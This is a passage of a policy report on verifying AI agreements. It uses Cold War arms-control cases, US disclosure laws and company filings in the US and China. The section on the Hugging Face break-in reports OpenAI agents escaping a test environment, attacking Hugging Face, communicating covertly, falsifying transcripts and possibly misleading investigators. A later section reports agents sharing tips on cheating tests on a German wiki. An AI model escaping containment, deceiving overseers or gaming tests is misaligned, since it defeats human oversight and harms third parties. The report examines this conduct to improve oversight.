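The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best evidence for the asymmetry argument. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, banned the development and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons but provided for no inspectors. Soviet leaders soon expanded their programme behind a network of nominally civilian institutes called Biopreparat. It employed tens of thousands of people, yet no senior insider described it to a Western government until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. Ken Alibek,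 Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992, the same year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

The countries keeping to the convention saw some signs of the Soviet defection, although the R Street Institute writes that they "never saw the defection coming". In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Émigrés spread word of the outbreak within months, and in 1980 the United States asked the Soviet Union to explain it. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, which some American scientists found plausible. American officials kept accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the convention throughout the 1980s, but they could not prove it. They also damaged their credibility by accusing it of supplying a toxin weapon called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, samples of which scientists later identified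 as mostly bee droppings.

The United States also gave up less by joining the convention than R Street implies. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, on the advice of his defence secretary, because he thought the country was safer without them, whatever other countries did. James Leonard, who led the American negotiators, later told senators that the United States had entered the convention "knowing that we could not know" whether others complied. The Soviet programme was dangerous, but the United States would still have had no biological weapons if it had refused to sign for lack of verification.

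The Krasnoyarsk radar was much harder to hide. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required both countries to place new early-warning radars at the edge of their territory, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could also help to guide a nationwide missile defence. In about 1979 Soviet engineers began building one in central Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. American satellites photographed it in 1983, before it was working, and Washington publicly accused Moscow of violating the treaty the following January. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space. It let American congressmen and reporters visit the site in 1987, and in October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar was an open violation of the treaty.

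In the missile gap, secrecy made Soviet forces look stronger than they were. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American analysts, who could not see most of the country, predicted that Moscow might have 500 intercontinental missiles ready within a few years. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. That August the first successful American spy satellite returned its film, and by September 1961 the analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. Moscow had broken no pledge. As with Iraq later, outsiders suspected weapons that did not exist, and Khrushchev's boasts had encouraged the suspicion.

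The American case is smaller. Nixon extended his ban to toxins, poisons made by living things, in February 1970, but CIA employees kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in a little-used vault. Edward Schantz, who had purified such toxin for the Army, estimated that this was a third of all the shellfish toxin ever made and enough to kill 55,000 people by injection. The officer responsible for moving it to the vault said he had thought it too costly to destroy. The Church Committee's *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (1976) reports that he and the colleague who ran the project agreed that they had told no superior. Only two or three CIA officers at a time had access to the agency's work with the Army laboratory. Schantz worked at the laboratory and had a top-secret clearance, but he did not know that the CIA was involved. When he asked for the unused toxin, he received a tenth of a gram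 and assumed that was all of it.

The toxin stayed in the vault for five years. The agency missed it in 1973 when it tried to identify all its questionable activities. In April 1975 an officer from outside the project told managers about the link with the Army laboratory, in response to repeated orders from the director, William Colby, to report such things. The agency searched and found the toxin on 20 May. It told Frank Church's Senate committee in mid-June, and the committee held public hearings in September.

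No reporter or senator found the toxin, but the officer might have kept quiet without pressure from Colby, who was demanding disclosures while Congress and the press investigated the agency. Once the agency had told the Senate, it had little chance of burying the matter. American openness did bring the toxin to light, although five years late.

The case is weaker evidence about treaties than it first appears. The convention had bound the United States only since March 1975, and it gave members until the end of that year to destroy their stocks, though Church said the stock breached both an international commitment and Nixon's order. There is also no sign that Nixon or the CIA's leaders knew about the stock. Leonard expected foreign governments to accept that the evasion was not deliberate policy, but also to trust American assurances less.

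The two biological cases support a version of the asymmetry argument that accounts for scale. The Soviet programme involved tens of thousands of people and stayed largely hidden for 17 years, while the American secret involved a handful of people and one small room and lasted five years. The American case suggests that openness gives little protection against a breach that needs only a few people. It does not suggest that Washington could have hidden a programme of Soviet size for as long as Moscow did.

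### Why openness did not reassure Moscow

American openness did not convince Soviet officials that the United States had given up biological weapons. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed Nixon's renunciation was a trick, and had seen their own work as a race against a hidden American programme. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that double agents working for the United States fed Moscow false reports of a continuing biological programme. The Senate hearings are unlikely to have helped, since they showed that some stocks had remained in storage despite Nixon's public order.

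Two decades of reporting by a free American press had not persuaded Alibek that the United States had no weapons programme. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found none. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted a report saying that there was one. His experience lends some support to a suggestion by Richard Shearer, an American Air Force colonel, that the United States could benefit from admitting Soviet inspectors even if Moscow did not admit American ones.

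### How treaties dealt with secrecy

The arms treaties of the 1970s worked around Soviet secrecy by limiting things that satellites could count. The 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defences let each side check the other with its own "national technical means", the diplomatic term for satellites and other remote sensors, so neither had to admit inspectors. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or use deliberate concealment to defeat them.

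The idea had been developing since at least 1958, when, according to a history from the National Reconnaissance Office, the American agency that runs spy satellites, Soviet diplomats proposed a warning system that combined aerial reconnaissance with observation posts along the East–West border. The phrase "existing means of detection" entered the test-ban talks in 1961. By 1963 it had become "national technical means," and the Soviets had contributed the word "technical."

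Nobody defined "national technical means". According to the usual American explanation, reported in SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, Moscow would not recognise American listening posts in third countries as legitimate, and Washington would not accept a definition that excluded them. The vagueness was useful because new kinds of sensor could come into use without a new negotiation.

The drawback of this arrangement was that negotiators set limits on what they could observe, which was not always what mattered most. As the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* explains, the treaties of the 1970s counted missile launchers instead of warheads, because counting warheads would have required inspections that Moscow refused. One launcher could hold a missile with ten warheads. The 1979 agreement partly closed this gap by counting every missile of a given type as carrying several warheads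 once a country had tested that type with several.

Before Mikhail Gorbachev, the two sides disagreed on how much checking was enough. The American arms-control agency called verification "the critical element", while the Soviet side, in a statement quoted by SIPRI, objected to "carrying it to absurd lengths". The Soviet position changed under Gorbachev. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed each side up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, whereas Khrushchev had refused to go beyond three. It also stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in each country. The Soviet government had become more willing to open up, as Truman's advisers had said it would have to be, and better sensors cannot explain the change. In 1992, members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed a treaty reviving Open Skies.

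### What carries over to AI

Satellites can look for a large AI data centre, as they could for the Krasnoyarsk radar but not for a vial of toxin. Analysts could tell from the radar's location and orientation that it broke the treaty, but they can't tell from the outside of a data centre what its chips are doing. The nearest equivalent to counting launchers would be to limit the number of chips, at each site or in each country, instead of trying to measure training runs directly. Chips, like launchers, would be an imperfect substitute for what the treaty was meant to limit.

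The most detailed proposals go well beyond what a satellite could check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitoring those above 10²², and forbidding anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed would take almost five years to reach the higher limit, but only about 18 days to reach the lower one. Because a cluster that size could be hidden in a cupboard, the proposal relies on supply-chain records, power data, whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and intelligence work to find it. This regime is much closer to the 1987 treaty than to those of 1972, and it would need a Chinese government as willing to admit inspectors as Gorbachev's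 was.

The ban on concealment would be simpler to copy. Two governments could promise not to disguise large data centres or hide their power supplies, and neither would have to let anyone inside. But satellites are only one source of information about AI, so a useful clause might also have to cover company records and procurement notices, which neither side treated as a means of verification in 1972.

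After the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, governments moved to underground tests, which it did not cover. A limit on large training runs might similarly push developers towards methods that need no new run. Daley's example is giving a finished model more computing power while it works on a problem, which can add new abilities. He also notes that scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods for the later treaty against all nuclear tests, but AI negotiators will not have that long.

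AI also leaves less time to react when a country openly abandons a pledge. The Washington Naval Treaty, R Street's other example, required two years' notice of withdrawal. Japan announced its withdrawal in December 1934, so the limits stayed in force until the end of 1936, and a battleship then took several years to build. An AI developer could train several generations of models in two years.

Inspectors after 1987 could watch workers crush or burn a missile and know that it was gone. Watching the owner of an AI model delete it would not give them the same certainty, because the owner could keep another copy. An agreement that required a country to destroy a dangerous model would have the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention, where a small hidden sample could restart a programme.

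No verified Cold War treaty is a close precedent for a promise to keep humans in charge of weapons, but there is a precedent for incident reporting. In April 1986, Swedish monitors detected radiation from Chernobyl two days after the explosion, and Moscow acknowledged the accident that evening. Within months, governments agreed on a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk left no such trace abroad, and Moscow took 13 years to admit its cause.

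## American leaks, whistleblowers and safety disclosures

A leak is usually the quickest way for information to leave an American AI company. An employee contacts a reporter, who looks for a second source or a document, asks the company for comment and publishes. But the employee first has to recognise a breach, and a broken pledge between governments is harder to recognise than an ordinary scandal. Engineers who start a training run know how large it is, but they may not know what their government has told China about it.

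Former employees can talk more freely than current ones, unless they have signed an agreement not to. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The news site Vox published the terms, and OpenAI dropped them within days.

Later that month, Fortune reported that OpenAI had never come close to giving its team working on the control of superhuman AI the computing power it had promised, according to the magazine's sources. Satellites could not have detected this shortfall. In July 2023, OpenAI had pledged the team a fifth of the computing power it then had. The pledge covered four years, so OpenAI could dispute whether it had broken it. Fortune's report came ten months after the pledge, and only after the team's two leaders had resigned.

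Whistleblowers go to officials or managers instead of the press. *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis by the California Legislature, describes their protection under SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, as "enhanced". Developers may not punish employees who work on catastrophic risks for reporting a serious danger, or a violation of SB 53, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The law does not protect reports to the press. It also does not cover violations of international agreements, so an engineer who reported a secret training run that broke one but endangered nobody would need another law's protection.

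Lawsuits can bring out documents that a company would never release. In discovery, each side can demand the other's relevant emails and question its staff under oath, and some of this material becomes public when lawyers file it or use it at trial. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over promises that went back to 2015, reached trial in spring 2026, two years after he first sued. Campaigners argued in the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) that evidence from the trial gave California reason to revisit its agreement on OpenAI's for-profit restructuring. Discovery requires a plaintiff with a legal claim, and a foreign government would not have one if its only complaint was that a political understanding had failed.

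Individual members of Congress can ask questions, but only a committee or a whole chamber can compel answers. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI in 2026 to ask whether it knew of other incidents like the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company refused to answer, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

### What developers must disclose

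Developers publish a safety report, called a system card, with most major models. It describes how they tested the model for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and what they found. Developers sometimes publish unwelcome results. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that the written reasoning of its new Astra model revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before. But developers choose most of the tests themselves, and they seldom publish a card for a model they keep in-house.

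SB 53 made some of this compulsory. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s about 290 days at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that developers can put the required transparency report inside a system card. Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 made New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follow SB 53, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes.

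| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Public | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model, with summaries of risk assessments | Largely the same |
| Officials only | Reports of critical safety incidents; regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | Incident reports, to the Department of Financial Services |
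| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | Similar |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The summaries of internal risks go to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. New York originally set its maximum penalties ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual sales for a company just above the revenue threshold.

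Foreign governments learn little from the confidential reports. California may share them with its legislature, its governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). From 2027, the state must publish an annual summary of incidents without identifying the companies. A developer that redacts a public document must say in general terms what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 does not require the transparency report to state training compute, so a reader could not use the report to check compliance with a limit on training runs.

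The federal government has tried to override state laws of this kind. The Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry in September 2025. In November, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), 36 attorneys general opposed a plan to override the laws through the annual defence bill, and Congress left the provision out. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. SB 53 was still in force when the break-in at Hugging Face tested it in July 2026. New York's law lets officials accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Congress could still close this channel of disclosure openly and legally, without breaking any pledge to China.

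### How the Hugging Face break-in became known

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the break-in, on 16 July, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert inside OpenAI's network led its staff to the agents. They linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, and OpenAI publicly admitted the link on 21 July, about ten days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

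OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents posting messages to each other and reaching the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what was happening. A company may therefore fail to report an incident unintentionally, because the people who would report it do not understand what colleagues have seen.

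SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the escape, even to the state. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists another category of reportable incident, in which a model deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. But the statute excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and it requires a report only if the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

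OpenAI then invited three outside investigators, two from the AI evaluation non-profit METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they could examine in six days at the company. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. From a sample of messages, they estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

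The investigators could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI set the dates the data covered. Almost all of it came from 7 July or later, and none came from after 13 July, although agents kept attacking OpenAI's own network until 19 July. The agreed questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it had investigated. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators kept the right to say whether a redaction mattered, and reported that, apart from the gaps they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

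Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. Copies of that model had joined the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Treaty inspectors would face similar limits unless they could choose the dates and bring their own tools. But they would not depend on the company's goodwill for their next visit. The AI researcher David Krueger told Nolan that such dependence was a structural weakness of groups like METR.

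Nine days after the investigators reported, Reuters revealed an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. Other OpenAI agents had spent about two months using DseWiki, a nearly dormant German programming site, to swap tips on cheating in tests. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits, many from accounts with OpenAI in their names. Reuters, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, also relied on two people familiar with the matter and reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI explained that the episode resembled others it had already described, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The edits began in mid-May, about 16 weeks before the story came out in early September, and anyone could have read the pages during that time.

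The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, as European law may require, but would not say when. The Commission was therefore better informed than the two congressmen, at least by September.

State attorneys general have more power to obtain records than a congressman who writes a letter. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 of them told OpenAI in early August to preserve its records. California served a subpoena around the end of September, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI's spokesman replied that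 the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

If the case goes ahead, discovery could produce a list of other incidents, the internal messages from May and the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents, which Forlini notes were missing from its report. Bonta argues that the safeguards were inadequate, so the evidence should also cover matters that the outside investigators could not examine. The public may not see all of this evidence, because judges often seal trade secrets and a settlement could end the case before trial.

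### Scoring companies on disclosure

Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It gives AI developers one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose about how they built their main model, what the model can do and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41 points. The 2024 average was 58, but some of the companies and questions changed between the two editions.

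IBM scored 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72. The other American companies scored much lower: Anthropic got 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Meta 31, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, got 32 and 26. The American average was 43 and the Chinese average 29, but without IBM and Writer the American average falls to 31. Two companies are too few to represent China, and the index counts disclosures without checking whether they are true. Still, the scores give little support to the idea that the leading American developers volunteer much more information than their Chinese rivals. Companies in the index were especially secretive about training compute.

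### Breaches of government pledges

No leak, lawsuit or safety report is known to have exposed an American breach of an AI agreement with another government, but the United States has had almost no such agreements to breach. The closest cases involve promises that companies made to governments. In Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to be open about how they tested their models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following March without a model card. Outsiders noticed almost immediately, and Google published a card about three weeks later. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise, which the company denied. Outsiders can easily spot a missing report, but if a published report includes a weak or falsified test, the staff who ran it might be the only people who know.

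Older pledges by the American government took longer to check. In 1962 the United States agreed in Geneva to respect the neutrality of Laos, then secretly armed and supplied a force of tens of thousands there. North Vietnam, which was breaking the same agreement on a larger scale, fought that force. American reporters described parts of the operation, but the Senate did not examine it closely until 1969. In 1985 the Reagan administration began approving secret arms shipments to Iran while pressing other countries not to sell Iran weapons. A Lebanese magazine exposed the shipments about 15 months later. Along with the CIA's toxin, these cases suggest delays of one to seven years. They cannot be used to calculate a detection rate, because breaches that stayed secret are missing from the record.

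A newspaper may also hold a story back. The New York Times delayed its report on warrantless wiretapping by the National Security Agency for about a year after the White House argued that publication would harm national security, and ran it in December 2005. That programme raised questions about domestic law rather than a pledge to another state, but a president who had ordered a secret AI project could make the same appeal to editors.

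The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose each insider independently has a 0.2 per cent chance of exposing a breach in a given year. With 500 insiders, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent over a year but only 24 per cent over the first 100 days. With ten insiders, it is 2 per cent over a year. The 0.2 per cent figure is illustrative, and real insiders don't act independently, since one resignation can encourage others to talk.

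On these assumptions, leaks are a reasonable check on a large commercial training run with hundreds of staff, provided some of them know about the limit. They are a poor check on whether a weapon waits for a human decision, because the few people who know usually hold security clearances and could go to prison for talking. Leaks may also become a weaker check on training as AI agents take over more of the work of building models, because companies will need fewer people who could notice a breach and report it.

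## Company filings and AI spending in both countries

Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose their finances, whether or not their employees are willing to talk. Before first selling shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO), a company issues a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks. Once its shares trade on an exchange, it reports results regularly and announces important events in between. Investors can sue if it misleads them, so its lawyers have reason to be careful.

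In the United States, a company must generally disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. Hong Kong and mainland China use similar tests. None of the three markets specifically requires a developer to state how many FLOP it used to train a model.

| | United States | Hong Kong | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular accounts | Every quarter | Every six months | Every quarter |
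| Usual deadline for accounts that include January's spending | About 10 May | 31 August | 30 April |
| Secrecy rule | Filings may not contain classified information | Mainland companies need official approval to hand over state secrets | Companies must leave out state secrets and may leave out some commercial ones |

A 100-day training run that started on 1 January would finish before any of these deadlines. Hong Kong is the slowest of the three because quarterly results are optional there, according to Asia Tech Review. In September 2025, President Trump called for American companies to report every six months too.

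Regulators do not vouch for what companies publish. Form S-1 is the filing that contains an American company's prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator, has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

### American spending

The largest American technology companies report their capital spending (money spent on buildings and equipment) every quarter. In 2025 Amazon spent about $130 billion, Google's parent Alphabet about $91 billion and Meta about $72 billion. Much of this went on data centres and chips, though Amazon's total also includes warehouses. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All five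 publish accounts, so a foreign analyst can follow the growth of most of the world's AI hardware through American filings.

The accounts show much less about who uses the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, which rents most of its computing power, used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational supply at the end of 2025. An analyst who adds a cloud company's spending to its customer's rental bill will count the same chips twice. Other chips may not appear in either company's capital spending. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) describes a reported $36 billion deal in which a specially created company would borrow money, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic.

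One company's filings can also contain information about another's finances. Microsoft, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, reported that OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's profit by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Given the size of the stake, OpenAI must have lost roughly $10 billion that quarter, although it published no accounts itself.

Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which had absorbed the AI developer xAI, disclosed in its prospectus of 20 May 2026 that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing at two data centres, Colossus and Colossus II. The fee was lower for the first two months, and either company could cancel with 90 days' notice. Willison (2026) reproduces the passage. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly figure, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. By October, further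 deals had raised the possible total to $120.5 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

The number of chips Anthropic was renting is hard to work out from that fee, because the deal also covered capacity at Colossus II, and the prospectus did not include a figure for it. The first Colossus site has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Smalera. If the deal covered only those, Anthropic was paying almost $8 per chip-hour. At $2 an hour, a plausible price for older chips, the same money would rent about 856,000 chips.

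SpaceX removed a cost figure from its IPO filing before publishing it. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft put the cost of the first two computing clusters at Colossus II at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry norm. An analyst who assumed the normal cost would have underestimated what SpaceX could build with its money. The company did disclose that AI infrastructure accounted for $7.72 billion of its $10.1 billion in capital spending in the first quarter of 2026, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*.

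### Anthropic's filing and OpenAI's

American companies can submit a draft prospectus to the SEC confidentially, and don't have to publish one until 15 days before they start presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had submitted a draft. At that stage the public learns nothing about the company's finances, and Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, notes that companies sometimes withdraw such drafts without the public finding out. OpenAI announced its own confidential submission a week later. According to Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*, the company said it expected the news to leak anyway.

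Anthropic's draft filing leaked, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described its contents on 21 October, five days before Anthropic (2026) announced the public version. The company raised a record $81.3 billion in its November IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI's draft is still confidential. Sam Altman said in September that the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) puts the sale in the first half of 2027.

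Earlier press reports could be checked against the published prospectus. In June, The Wall Street Journal put Anthropic's first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion, according to Smalera. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of the year. Forlini gives $11.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first. The leaked figure was therefore within about 3 per cent of the official one. This is only one figure, and companies seeking investors have good reason to let flattering ones out.

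Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in that half-year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Growth on this scale would have been obvious to a Chinese analyst.

Future spending is less certain, even with the prospectus. Forlini counts between $542 billion and $567 billion in commitments, Parekh found up to $750 billion in the leaked draft, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion. The totals probably differ partly because they include different items. If Forlini's total leaves out the SpaceX deals and the $125.2 billion in rent for data centres that Anthropic plans to lease directly, adding them gives between $788 billion and $813 billion. Some commitments may also never become spending,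 since the original SpaceX contract, for example, had a 90-day cancellation clause.

### The Hong Kong prospectuses

Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, five months before SpaceX listed in New York. Zhipu and MiniMax were the first companies anywhere to go public with AI models as their main business. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* goes through both prospectuses.

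MiniMax disclosed in its prospectus that it had no training clusters of its own and rented its computing power. It listed its cloud suppliers by letter instead of by name, but gave their locations. Five were Chinese, two were based in Singapore and one was incorporated in both countries. The locations matter for American export controls because a company that cannot buy advanced chips at home may be able to rent them abroad. The prospectus does not establish which chips the Singaporean suppliers used. All the cloud suppliers Zhipu listed were Chinese.

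Zhipu also described its business with the Chinese state. It earns part of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, which public bodies prefer for privacy. In the first nine months of 2025, telecommunications companies, most of them state-owned, accounted for 13.6 per cent of the revenue from these installations, and other public-sector customers accounted for 29.4 per cent. Zhipu and MiniMax gave yearly totals for government grants, and Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, had attracted more state money.

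Readers can sometimes easily identify customers that a filing leaves unnamed. Zhipu did not name its second-largest customer of 2025, but described it as a telecommunications operator with registered capital of 213.1 billion yuan and listings in both Shanghai and Hong Kong. ChinaTalk concluded that it was almost certainly the Ningxia branch of China Telecom. This method would not work with a vaguer description, such as a military research institute described only as a technology company. American companies also withhold customers' names. Nvidia, for instance, has reported that "Customer A" and "Customer B" accounted for a large part of its revenue.

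Since listing, Zhipu and MiniMax have had to publish results every half-year. In the first six months of 2026, Zhipu's revenue grew almost fivefold to $136 million, according to Asia Tech Review, and the share from cloud services rose from 15 to 86.5 per cent. MiniMax's research and development spending rose 139 per cent. An analyst in Washington can see from such figures that MiniMax is doing far more research than a year earlier, but not what the research is for.

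### China's large technology companies

Alibaba and Baidu are listed in both New York and Hong Kong, and Tencent is listed in Hong Kong. All three report capital spending. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and later said it might spend more. Fortune reported in July that Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026 alone, about 12 times the yearly average in Alibaba's original plan.

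Chinese companies have also disclosed problems that a secretive government might prefer to hide. Tencent's capital spending fell by 24 per cent from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2025, and its executives told investors that the supply of AI chips was limiting its spending. In the same quarter, Baidu wrote down its assets by 16.2 billion yuan because some of its older infrastructure was no longer efficient enough. Both disclosures gave American officials evidence about the effects of export controls without the need for spies.

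Chinese companies' accounts can be false. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that its staff had invented about 2.2 billion yuan in sales. That January, the American investment firm Muddy Waters had published an anonymous report alleging fraud, based on more than 11,000 hours of video from Luckin's shops. Investors who bet against a company's shares fund such investigations because they profit from exposing fraud. But Luckin had exaggerated its business, while a company breaking a limit on AI training would want to understate its spending, which nobody could check by counting customers.

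American inspectors have gained some access to Chinese companies' records. For years China refused to let them examine the work of Chinese auditors, citing state secrets among its reasons. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove companies from American exchanges if China kept refusing. Beijing agreed to inspections in August 2022, and American inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reading audit papers and interviewing auditors. In December they reported that they had received complete access for the first time. China accepted the inspections because its companies stood to lose American investors, and because audit papers reveal less than a visit to a laboratory would. An AI agreement would need a similarly large penalty for refusing inspections, which would involve more sensitive records.

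### Companies that publish little

DeepSeek, ByteDance and Huawei, three of the most important companies in Chinese AI, are private, so no stock exchange requires them to publish accounts. A private Chinese company must register its shareholders and capital with the authorities and file a yearly report, but it can choose not to make its revenue, profits and assets public. Outsiders have learned more about DeepSeek from a leaked investor meeting than from any official filing. Asia Tech Review names DeepSeek among the Chinese developers that might go public in the next year or so, and its prospectus would then reveal more about it.

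ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is also private. It gives financial information to its investors, some of them American, and reporters have often obtained it. Huawei publishes an annual report even though its shares are not publicly traded. In 2024 it spent 179.7 billion yuan on research and development, about a fifth of its revenue, but it did not report sales of its Ascend AI chips separately. An analyst checking a limit on compute would most want to know the number of those chips.

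The gap between listed and private companies also exists in America. OpenAI does not publish accounts for its business, and Delaware, where many American technology companies incorporate, does not require them to name their shareholders publicly. By this measure, DeepSeek discloses slightly more than a comparable private company in Delaware, though neither reveals how much computing power it buys.

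Several companies publish no accounts, so comparisons between the two industries depend partly on estimates. Epoch AI concluded in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies together earned about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic did. The estimate covers income from consumer apps, access to models, services for businesses and governments, and licence fees, as well as indirect income from cloud computing and advertising. Indirect income is the hardest to measure, since a better model may increase advertising sales even if no customer pays for the model. Even a large error would leave the Chinese companies well behind. They would therefore struggle to fund a training programme on the American scale from AI sales alone, and would need money from other businesses, investors or the state.

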